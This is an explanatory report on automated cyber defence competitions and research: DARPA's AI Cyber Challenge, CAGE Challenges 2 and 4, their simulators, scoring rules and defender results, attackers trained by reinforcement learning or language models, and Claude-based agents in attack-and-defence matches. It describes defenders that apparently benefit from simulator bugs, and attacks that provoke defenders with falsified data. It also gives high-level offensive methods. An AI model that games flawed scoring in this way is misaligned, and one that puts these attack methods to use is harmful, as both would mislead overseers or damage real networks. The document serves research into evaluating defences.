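The teams had to publish their systems as open-source software to accept their prizes. Four did so on August 8, 2025, the day DARPA announced the results, and the other three did so later. DARPA also released the referee's interface and the scoring software in a public archive, so outsiders can check far more of this contest than they could of the 2016 final. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

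The systems are not simple to adopt. They ran on large cloud clusters and could spend hundreds of dollars on a task, which Zhang and colleagues consider disproportionate for an individual developer or a small team. Georgia Tech researchers have since built OSS-CRS, a common framework meant to make such systems easier to run on open-source projects and to combine.

The finalists' software has continued to find flaws that nobody planted. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security body, reported in 2026 that Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the data-caching program memcached. Maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more, with fixes in progress. 42-b3yond-6ug had extended its system and used it to find 12 vulnerabilities in and around the Linux kernel and ten in other software.

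Publication gives attackers the same tools as defenders. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how the systems work could help someone build malicious ones, but they argue that software that also repairs flaws favours defenders. This advantage depends on the repairs being correct and on maintainers installing them before an attacker runs the same search.

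## CAGE Challenge 2, a trained defender against scripted attackers

The AI Cyber Challenge measured how well machines find and repair flaws in source code. The CAGE challenges cover a later stage, when an intruder is already inside a network and a program has to contain it. CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. A gym is a simulated environment for reinforcement learning. TTCP released the first challenge in August 2021, the second in April 2022 and the third in September 2022.

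All three run on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, an open-source simulator. At each time step, CybORG takes one action each from the attacker and the defender, then updates its record of every machine. No real exploits run, and the simulator's rules determine whether an attack succeeds. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG also supports emulation, which uses real software on virtual machines. The challenges used only the simulator.

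The first challenge ran until February 2022 on the same company network as the second, but with fewer actions for both sides. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page names Mindrake as the winner. That team trained a separate policy against each of the two active attackers and a third policy to choose between the first two.

The third challenge ran until February 2023 and moved to a network of aerial drones. Several defenders worked at once, each choosing its own actions, so one defender's choice could affect another's options.

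Researchers have studied the second challenge much more than the other two. It accepted entries from April 1 to July 11, 2022. According to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions*, the organisers built the security details into the simulator so that AI researchers without a security background could take part.

### The network and the defender's actions

The simulated network supports a factory and has 13 machines in three subnets. The user subnet contains five ordinary machines. The enterprise subnet contains three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet contains three more hosts and the operational server, which the factory depends on to operate. Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker has to move through them in that order.

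At each step, the defender receives 52 bits, four for each machine, which describe the machine's state and any sign of an attacker. Some attacks raise no alert, and a program that imitates ordinary users sets off false alerts.

In reply, the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can sleep, which means doing nothing, or monitor the whole network. The other 143 actions are 11 commands that it can aim at any of the 13 machines:

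- **Analyse** examines one machine closely for traces of an attacker.
- **Remove** expels an attacker that has only ordinary access. It fails against one with root access, meaning full control of the machine.
- **Restore** returns a machine to a known good state. It expels any attacker but interrupts the machine's work.
- **Decoy**, which comes in eight versions, sets up a fake service for the attacker to waste time on.

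Human defenders have more options than this, and *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* criticises CybORG for leaving them out.

### The scripted attackers

The attacker starts every episode with root access to one user machine, and the defender can never expel it from there. The attacker takes over other machines in a fixed sequence: it lists the machines on a subnet, scans one for services, exploits a service to get in, and escalates its access to root. Exploits usually give only ordinary access, but escalation never fails, so the defender often has a single step in which Remove will work. Once the attacker has root access to the operational server, it can use the Impact action to disrupt the factory.

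*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the challenge, describes three attackers. B-line knows the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. According to a copy of a developer guide on Ecosyste.ms, that route goes through one user machine, one of two enterprise servers and a further enterprise server before reaching the target. Meander has no prior knowledge and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. The third attacker, called Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone.

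### The reward and a short episode

At every step the defender receives

reward = −0.1 × (*h* − 1) − *s* − *r* − 10*i*

where *h* is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root access, *s* is the number of such servers, *r* is 1 if the defender used Restore, and *i* is 1 if the attacker carried out an Impact. The formula subtracts 1 from *h* because of the machine that the attacker always holds. The best possible score is zero.

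The following episode is an illustration worked from these rules, with the attacker moving first in each step.

| Step | Attacker | Defender | Reward | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the user subnet | Monitors | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Scans a user machine | Monitors | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Gets ordinary access to it | Monitors, but receives no alert | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Escalates to root | Analyses the machine and finds the attacker | −0.1 | −0.1 |
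| 5 | Scans an enterprise server | Tries Remove, which fails | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 6 | Gets ordinary access to the server | Restores the user machine | −1 | −1.2 |
| 7 | Escalates to root on the server | Analyses the server | −1 | −2.2 |
| 8 | Lists the enterprise subnet | Restores the server | −1 | −3.2 |

If the defender had used Remove on the user machine in step 3, the score would still have been zero at that point, and the attacker would have had to break in again.

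If the defender had done nothing, B-line could have reached its first Impact in step 15, with the running score at −27.2. The attacker would then hold one extra user machine and three servers and repeat the Impact, so the defender would lose another 13.1 points in each later step. The total over 100 steps would be about −1,141. The organisers measured an average of −1,134 for an idle defender against B-line, so the script must run with almost no failures when the defender does nothing.

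### When the reward makes disruption worthwhile

The defender loses one point for restoring any machine. It loses 0.1 points for each step an attacker has root access on a user machine, one point per step on a server, and ten points for an Impact. Restoring a server therefore breaks even after one step, while restoring a user machine takes ten, unless it also keeps the attacker from moving further. This scoring favors a defender that restores servers immediately but tolerates an intruder on a user machine, especially near the end of an episode.

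The organisers' simple baselines show that a defender can score badly either by doing nothing or by using only Restore. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) reproduce the scores in *Beyond CAGE*. Over 100 steps against B-line, a defender that only used Restore averaged −184, far better than the idle defender. But over 30 steps against the slower Meander, it averaged −44, worse than both the idle defender (−39) and one that chose actions at random (−33).

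The restoring defender also damaged the network when nobody was attacking it. Its published total is about 165 points worse than its losses to B-line and Meander combined. The difference must come from the three runs against the inactive attacker. Those runs lasted 180 steps in all, so the defender restored a machine in roughly nine steps out of ten. Almost all the trained defenders lost no points in the same runs.

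Training with other rewards produces different defenders. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders on a faster version of the Challenge 2 simulator. Some received the standard penalties, while others received only a reward of one point for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet. Bates and colleagues then counted compromised machines directly, including any that the attacker took and lost within a single step, which the standard reward misses.

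| | Standard reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5 percent of runs | 2.02 | 3.11 |
| Escalations to root on enterprise machines, per episode | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Impacts on the operational server, per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The simple reward had no penalty for Restore, yet the defenders trained with it used Restore less, and mostly on user machines. Bates and colleagues recommend rewards of this kind as the default because they define the goal without assigning a value to each action. Their results for this network only partly support that advice. The defenders trained with the simple reward kept the attacker away from the servers much better on average than those trained with the standard penalties, but they did worse in bad runs and let the attacker disrupt the factory about nine times as often. An operator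 who cared mainly about keeping the factory running might prefer the standard penalties.

### The submitted defenders

Teams submitted 18 defenders. The organisers ran each one against every attacker for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps) and added up the averages. Kiely and colleagues sort the entries into four classes. Most of the better ones used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change a policy.

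A single-policy defender uses one trained neural network. A hierarchical defender has several policies and a selector, which usually tries to recognise the attacker and hands control to the policy trained against it. In an ensemble, many policies vote on each action. The only entry in the fourth class searched through possible future moves instead of using deep learning. It was so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes per setting, and it scored lowest.

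| Defender | Entries with full scores | Best total | Best entry against B-line, 100 steps | Best entry against Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 6 | −54.6 | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Ensemble | 5 | about −57 | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| Single policy | 6 | about −70 | −19.6 | −18.7 |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | | −95.5 | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Restore only | | −823.9 | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Do nothing | | −3,112.2 | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |

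CardiffUni won with a hierarchical defender. Wolk and colleagues at Apple came second with an ensemble of ensembles that contained 37 policies but needed only 28 milliseconds per decision. The winners of the first challenge took the next three places, also with hierarchical defenders. Over 100 steps, the leaders lost little more than ten points, the penalty for leaving one extra user machine in the attacker's hands.

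Kiely and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical class was the most capable, but hierarchy alone doesn't explain the results. One hierarchical entry, also from Apple, came 14th and lost almost 58 points to Meander over 100 steps, more than three times as many as the winner. It used one policy to choose the type of action and another to choose the machine, whereas the successful hierarchical entries divided the work by attacker. Identifying the attacker was easier than recognising an intruder in practice, because only two attackers were active and both were known beforehand.

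### What the leading defenders had learned

The two best defenders kept the attacker out in different ways. CardiffUni's analysed machines and used Remove before the attacker could escalate, which required identifying the machine under attack in time. Apple's relied heavily on decoys, which take the defender one step to set up and usually occupy the attacker for at least two. CardiffUni's used more decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing the attacker in long ones.

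Apple's ensemble also behaved differently against each opponent. Against B-line it mostly set up one decoy, an imitation of the file-transfer program Femitter. Against Meander it spread different decoys across the network and restored more machines. These choices suit the scripts. B-line keeps repeating its planned route, so a narrow set of decoys is enough to block it.

Wolk and colleagues measured how much poor information hurt the defenders by training a comparison defender that received no false or missing alerts and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.7, almost the same as CardiffUni's entry. Against B-line, Apple's ensembles did better than the comparison defender. Wolk and colleagues attribute this to the attackers' predictability, because a policy that has learned a fixed route can anticipate the next move without seeing it.

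Faults in the simulator may also have helped. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that the Challenge 2 version misidentified one decoy as another and made Femitter decoys impossible to remove from a machine. Some exploits reliably triggered the reward's penalties while others did not, and successful attacks on certain machines were less likely to appear in the defender's observations. They think the bugs probably influenced the defenders' strategies. The leading entries favored Femitter decoys, which fits that view, but nobody has retrained those entries on the corrected simulator to check.

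A defender can also learn to depend on taking turns with the attacker, though attackers on a real network don't take turns. Bates and colleagues varied the order of moves in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, and trained new defenders under each order. With the usual detailed penalties, the attacker held an average of 5.7 machines when it moved first, 4.0 when the defender moved first, and 13.2 when the order was random, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row.

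### Unfamiliar attackers and altered networks

Wolk and colleagues tested Apple's six entries against an attacker none of them had faced, a version of Meander changed so that it could attack machines it had already exploited. The change made Meander less efficient because it wasted moves on machines it still held. All the untrained baselines scored better against this version, but five of the six trained defenders scored worse.

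| Defender, 100 steps | Original Meander | Altered Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −972.4 | −794.0 |
| Restore only | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Ensemble of ensembles | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Single policy trained on one attacker after another | −18.2 | −24.7 |
| Tuned single PPO policy | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Apple's hierarchical entry | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The point losses were small, and the trained defenders still performed far better than the baselines. But a weaker attacker did more damage simply because it behaved in an unfamiliar way, so a more capable one might do much more.

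Changes to the network did more harm. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the operating systems of two enterprise servers, the ensemble of ensembles' score fell from −57 to −172. Each decoy works only on certain operating systems, and each bit of the observation refers to a particular machine, so the defender kept setting up decoys that no longer worked on those servers. Giving the attacker extra routes while leaving the machines unchanged lowered the score only to −71. The restore-only rule's score stayed within a few percent of its original value throughout.

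Training against more attackers may help. Kiely and colleagues expected a single policy trained against every attacker to do worse against each one than a specialist would. But in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained only against Meander scored slightly worse against Meander than one trained against both attackers. Training against varied attackers still has limits. In *Trident* (2026), attackers tailored to particular Challenge 4 defenders made those defenders' losses several times larger.

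### From simulation to emulated networks

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts: how faithfully the environment reproduces machines, users and attackers, and how well the designers modelled the defender's task. A policy that exploits a quirk of the simulator can score well in it but behave unpredictably elsewhere.

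Direct evidence on CybORG is limited. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the simulator's original report, in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66 percent of the time on the matching emulator. Even moving between simulators can be difficult. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) reports that trained attackers' win rate fell from 99.1 to 47.4 percent in a different simulator, with their observations and actions translated.

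*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of defenders, although the test used neither CybORG nor the Challenge 2 entries. The researchers trained defenders in a different simulator, then ran them on 37 virtual machines at a Swedish military cyber range. An automated tool attacked the network for two hours while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could power off a machine or block its traffic to other subnets.

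Nyberg and colleagues penalized the defender for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the defence had disabled, weighting each machine by its importance. They tested one attacker that explored widely and another that headed for a payroll server. The table gives the average penalty with the simulated employees present, so lower is better.

| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker | Share of the direct-attacker cost caused by the defence |
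|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Trained with some wrong alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 | 815 |

Doing nothing worked better against the direct attacker than any automated defender. The trained defenders limited the intrusion, but they shut down so many healthy machines that they did more damage than the attack. False alarms caused most of this damage. Adding a 1 percent error rate to the alerts during training cut the total harm by more than half, because the defender learned to wait more often.

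An idle defender did much better on the Swedish range than in Challenge 2, partly because of the scoring formula. In CybORG, restoring a machine deducts one point once, and the machine returns to work. On the Swedish range, a disabled machine added to the penalty at every later step, and the defender had no command to restore it. By the averages in the table, the attacker's damage would have had to count about 3.4 times as much for the best automated defender to beat an idle one against the direct attacker.

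The human operators had the same two commands as the automated defenders but incurred far lower penalties, mainly because they were better at ignoring false alarms. Only five people took part, three against the direct attacker and two against the other, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Training on the emulated network would avoid the transfer, but it is slow. Wolk and colleagues cite a small emulated network on which one episode took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million episodes would take decades on a single copy. Du and Kiekintveld reduced the number of emulated episodes needed by having their defender learn a model of the network and practise mostly inside it. They trained it for three days on eight emulated machines running real software. An episode lasted about eight minutes, so there was time for roughly 500 if they ran one after another. The defender's losses were about half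 those of two standard learning methods given the same computing resources.

Du and Kiekintveld also used two attackers that respond differently to decoys. One withdraws from a machine at the first suspicious sign, while the other carries on if the target looks valuable enough. A decoy drives the first away but may barely delay the second, so the defender must infer which attacker it faces. Both attackers follow fixed scripts, and the experiment did not include attackers that retrain against the defender.

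## CAGE Challenge 4, teams of defenders and attackers that learn

In Challenge 2, one program defended all 13 machines. Each machine added to the network gives such a program more alerts to process and more actions to choose from. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, the organisers' paper on CAGE Challenge 4, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) give this scaling problem as their reason for testing several defenders that learn to work together. TTCP released the challenge on February 20, 2024, and the competition ran from the end of March to May 10.

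### A network divided among five defenders

The network has eight zones, each with 4 to 16 machines. Two deployed networks, A and B, each contain a restricted zone and an operational zone. The headquarters has three zones, and a contractor network controls the drones. The simulator changes the number of machines and their services from episode to episode, so a defender cannot memorise the layout.

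One defender guards each of the four deployed zones, and a fifth guards the whole headquarters. The attacker starts in the contractor network, which has no defender, and always keeps a foothold there.

Each defender receives alerts only from its own part of the network. Some defenders can also send each other eight-bit messages, regardless of the firewall rules. Actions now take time: two steps to analyse a machine or set up a decoy, three to remove malicious processes and five to restore a machine.

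The attacker faces similar delays. A fast scan of a machine takes one step and has a 75 percent chance of raising an alert, while a quiet scan takes three steps and has a 25 percent chance. An exploit takes four steps, and gaining root access takes two more. The scripted attacker chooses among these actions with fixed probabilities that depend on how far it has got with a machine. After scanning one, for example, it usually has a 50 percent chance of trying an exploit, and otherwise looks for decoys or more machines.

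Each machine's simulated user raises a false alert in about 1 percent of its actions. A user who opens a phishing email can also let a new red agent into a zone, so firewalls alone can't keep attackers out.

### Penalties that follow the mission

Each episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases: a planning phase, a mission run from network A, and a mission run from network B. The table shows how many points the defending team loses for each event in four parts of the network.

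| Zone and event | Planning | Mission A | Mission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: user cannot work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Headquarters: attack succeeds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restricted zone A: user cannot work | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Restricted zone A: user cannot reach a service | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Operational zone A: user cannot work | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Operational zone A: attack succeeds | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Contractor network: user cannot reach a service | 5 | 0 | 0 |
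| Contractor network: attack succeeds | 5 | 0 | 0 |

"Attack succeeds" means that a red agent disrupts a machine with the Impact action or that a user reaches a compromised service.

These penalties make the timing of a repair important. Under the published rules, restoring a machine in operational zone A could lose the team up to 5 points during planning and up to 50 during mission A if the machine's user tried to work in all five steps.

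The firewall policy changes with the mission too. During mission A, operational zone A should have no outside connections, and restricted zone A should connect only to headquarters. The defenders receive the new policy automatically but must open and close the firewalls themselves. If they leave a prohibited link open, the attacker may use it, and if they close a permitted one, users lose access.

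### The hierarchical defender, step by step

A defender in this network has between 92 and 242 actions to choose from, depending on its zones. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) introduces H-MARL, a method that makes this choice easier by splitting it into two steps. A master policy selects the type of task, then a separate sub-policy for that task selects the machine and the action.

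Suppose an attacker has gained root access to a machine through a phishing email.

1. An alert appears. The simulator reports each alert only once, so the defender stores it until it has dealt with the machine.
2. An alert alone may be false, so the master policy chooses to investigate. The investigation sub-policy picks this machine to analyse.
3. The analysis finds a malicious file with root access. The defender records it as an indicator of compromise and ranks it above a file with ordinary access or a visit to a decoy.
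4. The master policy now chooses to recover. The recovery sub-policy, which sees only these clear indicators, picks a machine to clean or restore.
5. The defender waits until the action has finished before choosing again.

Singh and colleagues built several versions of H-MARL. In H-MARL Expert, the master policy is a fixed rule that chooses to recover if there are indicators of compromise and to investigate otherwise. Only the sub-policies learn, each from the steps in which it acted. H-MARL Meta keeps those trained sub-policies unchanged and trains a master policy to replace the rule. H-MARL Collective trains the master policy and sub-policies simultaneously.

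They compared these with defenders that each used a single policy. During training, a second neural network called a critic estimates future reward. One set of single-policy defenders had critics that used data only from the defenders' own zones, and another had a critic that used data from the whole computer network. The table gives average scores against the standard attacker and three altered scripts, along with the share of recoveries that defenders carried out on clean machines.

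| Defender | Standard | Stealthy | Aggressive | Impact-focused | Recoveries on clean machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.5 | −99.5 | −118.2 | −173.2 | 27% |
| H-MARL Meta | −181.6 | −184.8 | −207.7 | −278.8 | 39% |
| H-MARL Collective | −237.6 | −204.2 | −282.5 | −350.2 | 63% |
| Single policy, local critics | −179.8 | −165.8 | −227.9 | −247.2 | 73% |
| Single policy, shared critic | −245.7 | −217.5 | −256.0 | −333.0 | – |

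The simple rule beat the learned master policy against every attacker. Against the standard attacker, Meta scored about as well as the single policy with local critics, but its master policy trained three to five times faster. The shared critic looked better in training but worse in these tests, where each defender had to act on local information alone.

The rule had an advantage only when the right choice was obvious. Singh and colleagues added a third sub-policy for blocking traffic between zones. No simple rule determines when blocking is worth the disruption, so when there were no indicators, they had the master policy choose blocking at random a quarter of the time. Training was unstable with this rule but stable with Meta. When they removed the penalty for leaving users unable to reach a service, the defenders blocked traffic four times as often.

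Better information also raised the reward in tests with a single policy. Remembering old alerts raised it by 12 percent, evidence of malicious files added another 42 percent, and records of decoy visits added 11 percent.

### What the scores measure

The best-documented entry on the official leaderboard is Cybermonic's KEEP, which scored −193.68. KEEP represents the network as a graph of machines, files and connections. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran KEEP and another defender, H-MARL Expert. KEEP averaged −191.34 and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, both close to their published scores. A team that does nothing against the scripted attacker scores about −6,593, so both defenders prevent nearly all of that loss.

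The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every Restore order, a penalty missing from the published tables. KEEP sends about 77 such orders per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, which accounts for about 40 points of the gap.

The simulator also discards any order that reaches a busy defender, without reporting an error, but still deducts points if the order was a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL both check whether a defender is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its average loss rose from 136 to 282 points, even though the simulator carried out the same actions in every step of all 100 episodes.

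Chance also affects the ranking. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, which gives its 100-episode average a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two leaderboard entries are only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, that gap in the official test is too small to establish which is better.

Some of the loss is also outside the defenders' control. Singh and colleagues estimate that the attacker gains about 60 points per episode in the undefended contractor network. Those points and the penalty for Restore orders would together explain roughly three-quarters of H-MARL Expert's loss.

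### Messages, and defenders built on language models

The defenders shared a reward but had little need to coordinate, because each red agent mostly stayed in its own zone. To test whether messages between defenders helped, Singh and colleagues built an attacker that scanned other zones half the time. Their defenders relied heavily on decoys and used seven of the eight bits in each message to identify the machine that had visited a decoy. The messages improved the score only slightly.

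Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) designed a fuller protocol in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* so that language-model agents could defend the network alongside trained agents.

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | One bit per defender, set to 1 if the sender has seen malicious activity coming from that defender's network |
| 5 and 6 | The sender's own state: no compromise (00), scan or remote exploit (01), ordinary access lost (10), root access lost (11) |
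| 7 | Set to 1 if the sender is busy |

The message 10000101, for example, means the sender has seen an attack from defender 0's network, has lost ordinary access on one of its own machines, and is busy.

Castro and colleagues compared a team of five agents running the language model GPT-4o-mini with a team of five they trained using KEEP's method. They averaged the results over several scripted attackers.

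| | Trained team | Language-model team |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −493 | −2,547 |
| Average running time of an experiment | 45 seconds | 4,705 seconds |

The scores are rough because each setting had only two episodes. The trained team also did far worse than the published KEEP, so it is hard to tell whether the messages helped it. But the gap between the two teams is large, and against the impact-focused attacker the language-model team did worse than having no defenders.

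One clear advantage of the language models was that they needed no training on this network. They could read observations in plain language, give a reason for each action and respond to warnings from trained teammates. In a mixed team with one language-model agent, o3-mini scored best of the models tested but was the slowest.

The agents' mistakes came partly from their instructions. The prompt described how restoring a machine disrupts users but left out the scoring rules, and the o3-mini agent avoided Restore, preferring decoys and analysis. The prompt also left out the option to wait. In about a fifth of its 499 recorded decisions in one episode, that agent ordered an analysis while a decoy was still being set up. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders. The agents also sometimes misread messages, for instance by attributing defender 3's message to defender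 4.

These were small models from 2024 and early 2025, with no memory of the episode beyond a short observation. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the problems of one early design than of the limits of language models as defenders.

### Attackers trained against a fixed defender

All the defenders so far faced attackers with fixed scripts. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, May 2026) reported an attacker that learned to fight H-MARL Expert.

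Their design divides the work between a language model, which does not learn, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Every 20 steps, or after a failed action, the model receives a summary of the network and sets a goal, a target and a level of risk. The controller then chooses one of ten actions at each step. It earns whatever the defenders lose, plus rewards for progress: 0.5 points for scanning a machine, 5 for breaking in and 3 for gaining root access, with 8 more for the first break-in to a defended zone. It also earns 1 point for following the model's plan and loses 0.3 for departing from it.

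Each attacker played 200 episodes, and an episode counted as a success if the attacker broke into at least one machine through its own exploit.

| Attacker | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with trained controller | 200 |
| The same, with written notes after each episode | 199 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with trained controller | 188 |
| The same, with written notes after each episode | 182 |
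| QwQ-32B alone, the best of 14 language models | 60 |
| Trained controller alone | 0 |

The small general-purpose Qwen3 model planned better than Foundation-Sec, a larger model trained on security texts. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3's more reliable output and fewer planning failures. On its own, the controller learned to repeat a single scanning action. The researchers had designed the rewards for the combined system and did not tune them for the controller alone, so the controller's result of zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning needs a language model.

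One break-in per episode is also a low standard for an attacker. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the ordinary scripted attacker held about 19 percent of the machines on average against the same defender, although that figure may include the undefended contractor network. Shaikh and colleagues did not run the scripted attacker for comparison, and a break-in count doesn't measure how much damage the defenders allowed.

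*Trident* measures the damage directly. Its planner, a seven-billion-parameter language model, reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a complete strategy before the episode starts. Another model turns the strategy into a program, which runs against the defenders. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planner to favour strategies that reach more machines and disrupt more services. The researchers trained a separate planner against each defender and kept that defender's policy fixed.

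| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against *Trident* |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 |
| Another H-MARL version | −941 | −2,242 |
| Separate single policies | −171 | −1,717 |

The average loss increased by 628 percent. A simpler attacker that learned its actions one step at a time increased it by only 36 percent and did less damage than the standard script against one of the four defenders. In a different simulator, CyberWheel, the planner learned to abandon a target after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys.

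The standard attacker chooses its next machine at random and spends much of its time scanning, even after gaining root access. Rice and colleagues wrote a more focused script by hand, using *Trident*'s format for describing strategies. It escalates faster, returns to machines it already controls and spends most of its time there disrupting services. Without training, it brought H-MARL Expert down to −843, almost exactly as low as *Trident* did, and KEEP to −1,116. Exposing H-MARL Expert's weakness therefore did not require learning, although *Trident* found a considerably stronger attack on KEEP.

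To defend against the focused script, Rice and colleagues added a supervisor that could see every machine's true state and order restorations whenever a defender was free. It recovered 67 percent of the extra loss for KEEP and 59 percent for H-MARL. Real defenders do not have perfect information, but the result suggests that much of the damage came from finding or treating compromised machines too late.

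### When the other side learns too

Joint training, in which both sides keep learning from each other, may not produce a strong defender. Suppose an attacker can strike zone A or zone B, a defender can watch only one of them, and the attacker scores a point for striking the unwatched zone. If each side in turn trains against the other's latest choice, the defender moves to the attacker's zone, the attacker switches to the other one, and the cycle repeats. Play settles only if both sides choose each zone with equal probability, which limits the attacker to half a point on average. If training stops while the defender always watches A, it will lose every time to an attacker that strikes B.

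*Trident* and the experiment by Shaikh and colleagues each cover the half of such a cycle in which the attacker learns while the defender stays fixed. *Trident* proposes the full cycle as future work. Rice and colleagues tried the other half by training KEEP further against their focused script. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

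| Attacker used for further training | Change in KEEP's average score, by seed |
|---|---|
| Focused script | +72, +109, +26 |
| Milder version of the script | −52, +70, −124 |

KEEP had been losing about 1,116 points to the focused script, so the best run removed less than a tenth of the loss. Training against the milder version made KEEP worse against that same attacker in two of the three runs. Faults in KEEP's published training program may contribute, including that it learns from only a fifth of the episodes it generates. These experiments show that a defender may fail to catch up even with an attacker that does not change. Because the attacker could not respond to the retrained defender, they do not show whether the two sides would settle into stable strategies or keep cycling.

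### False alarms and provoked responses

The defenders often treated healthy machines as infected. In Singh and colleagues' tests, nearly three-quarters of the single policy's recoveries were on clean machines, compared with 39 percent for H-MARL Meta, yet the two scored about the same. An operator could not have told from the score alone which of them disrupted more healthy machines.

Caution is important because there can be so many false alerts. On a network of 80 machines, if every user acted in each of the 500 steps, a false-alert rate of 1 percent would produce about 400 false alerts per episode. Restoring a machine after each one would lose about 400 points in penalties alone, about twice KEEP's total loss. False alarms did similar harm on the Swedish military range.

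An attacker could try to provoke such responses on purpose. In Challenge 4, a fast scan takes one step and usually raises an alert, while a defender that responds with Restore is busy for five steps. But the trained attackers had little reason to learn this tactic. *Trident* rewarded its planner for break-ins and disruption, not for wasted repairs. Shaikh and colleagues' controller was rewarded for the defenders' losses, but it could get a larger reward by breaking into a machine.

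In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) treat provocation as a central threat. They model an attacker that controls some of the defender's data sources and can slightly alter, delay or replay their reports. The attacker can also insert false records into the history the defender learns from. Normal activity may then look like an attack, and the defender may cut off healthy machines.

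Their remedy restricts the order of actions so that a system must gather evidence after an alert before it can take a disruptive response. Two policies then assess each decision, one rewarded mainly for stopping threats and the other mainly for preventing unjustified disruption. The researchers call the cautious policy the red team, but it does not attack the network. If the two policies disagree strongly, the system stops and asks a person.

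On CICIoT2023, a dataset for connected devices, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad report a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent, against 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three earlier methods. This rate covers mistaken detections or responses but not the service lost through them. The remedy also relies on a human supervisor to settle the disagreement, so an attacker who can make the evidence ambiguous might delay the defence instead of provoking it. A defender with no supervisor would need another way to settle the disagreement.

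## Language-model agents in attack-and-defence matches

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems are better at attacking or defending. In *Cybersecurity AI*, they report 23 attack-and-defence matches between language-model agents on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking practice. The agents competed on machines running real software, whereas the CAGE defenders worked in a simulator.

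### The rules of a match

Each match lasted 15 minutes. The two teams received identical Linux machines with vulnerable services, and each team ran two agents at once. The blue agent defended the team's machine and had full control of it from the start. The red agent attacked the rival's machine, starting with only its network address. All four agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They used CAI, an open-source program from the Spanish company Alias Robotics that lets language models operate security tools.

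The blue agents had to keep services running and could not change passwords, block all incoming connections or alter the flags. The red agents could not flood the rival with traffic, destroy system files or guess passwords by brute force.

A team earned 100 points for the rival's user flag, which required only ordinary access, and 200 for the root flag, which required full control. The platform also checked each team's services throughout the match and twice awarded up to 100 points for availability. A team that did nothing could therefore score 200 if its services stayed up, although flags were worth far more relative to availability than in the 2016 final.

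### What the agents achieved

With two teams in each of 23 matches, there were 46 team entries.

| Outcome | Entries | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue agent detected a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
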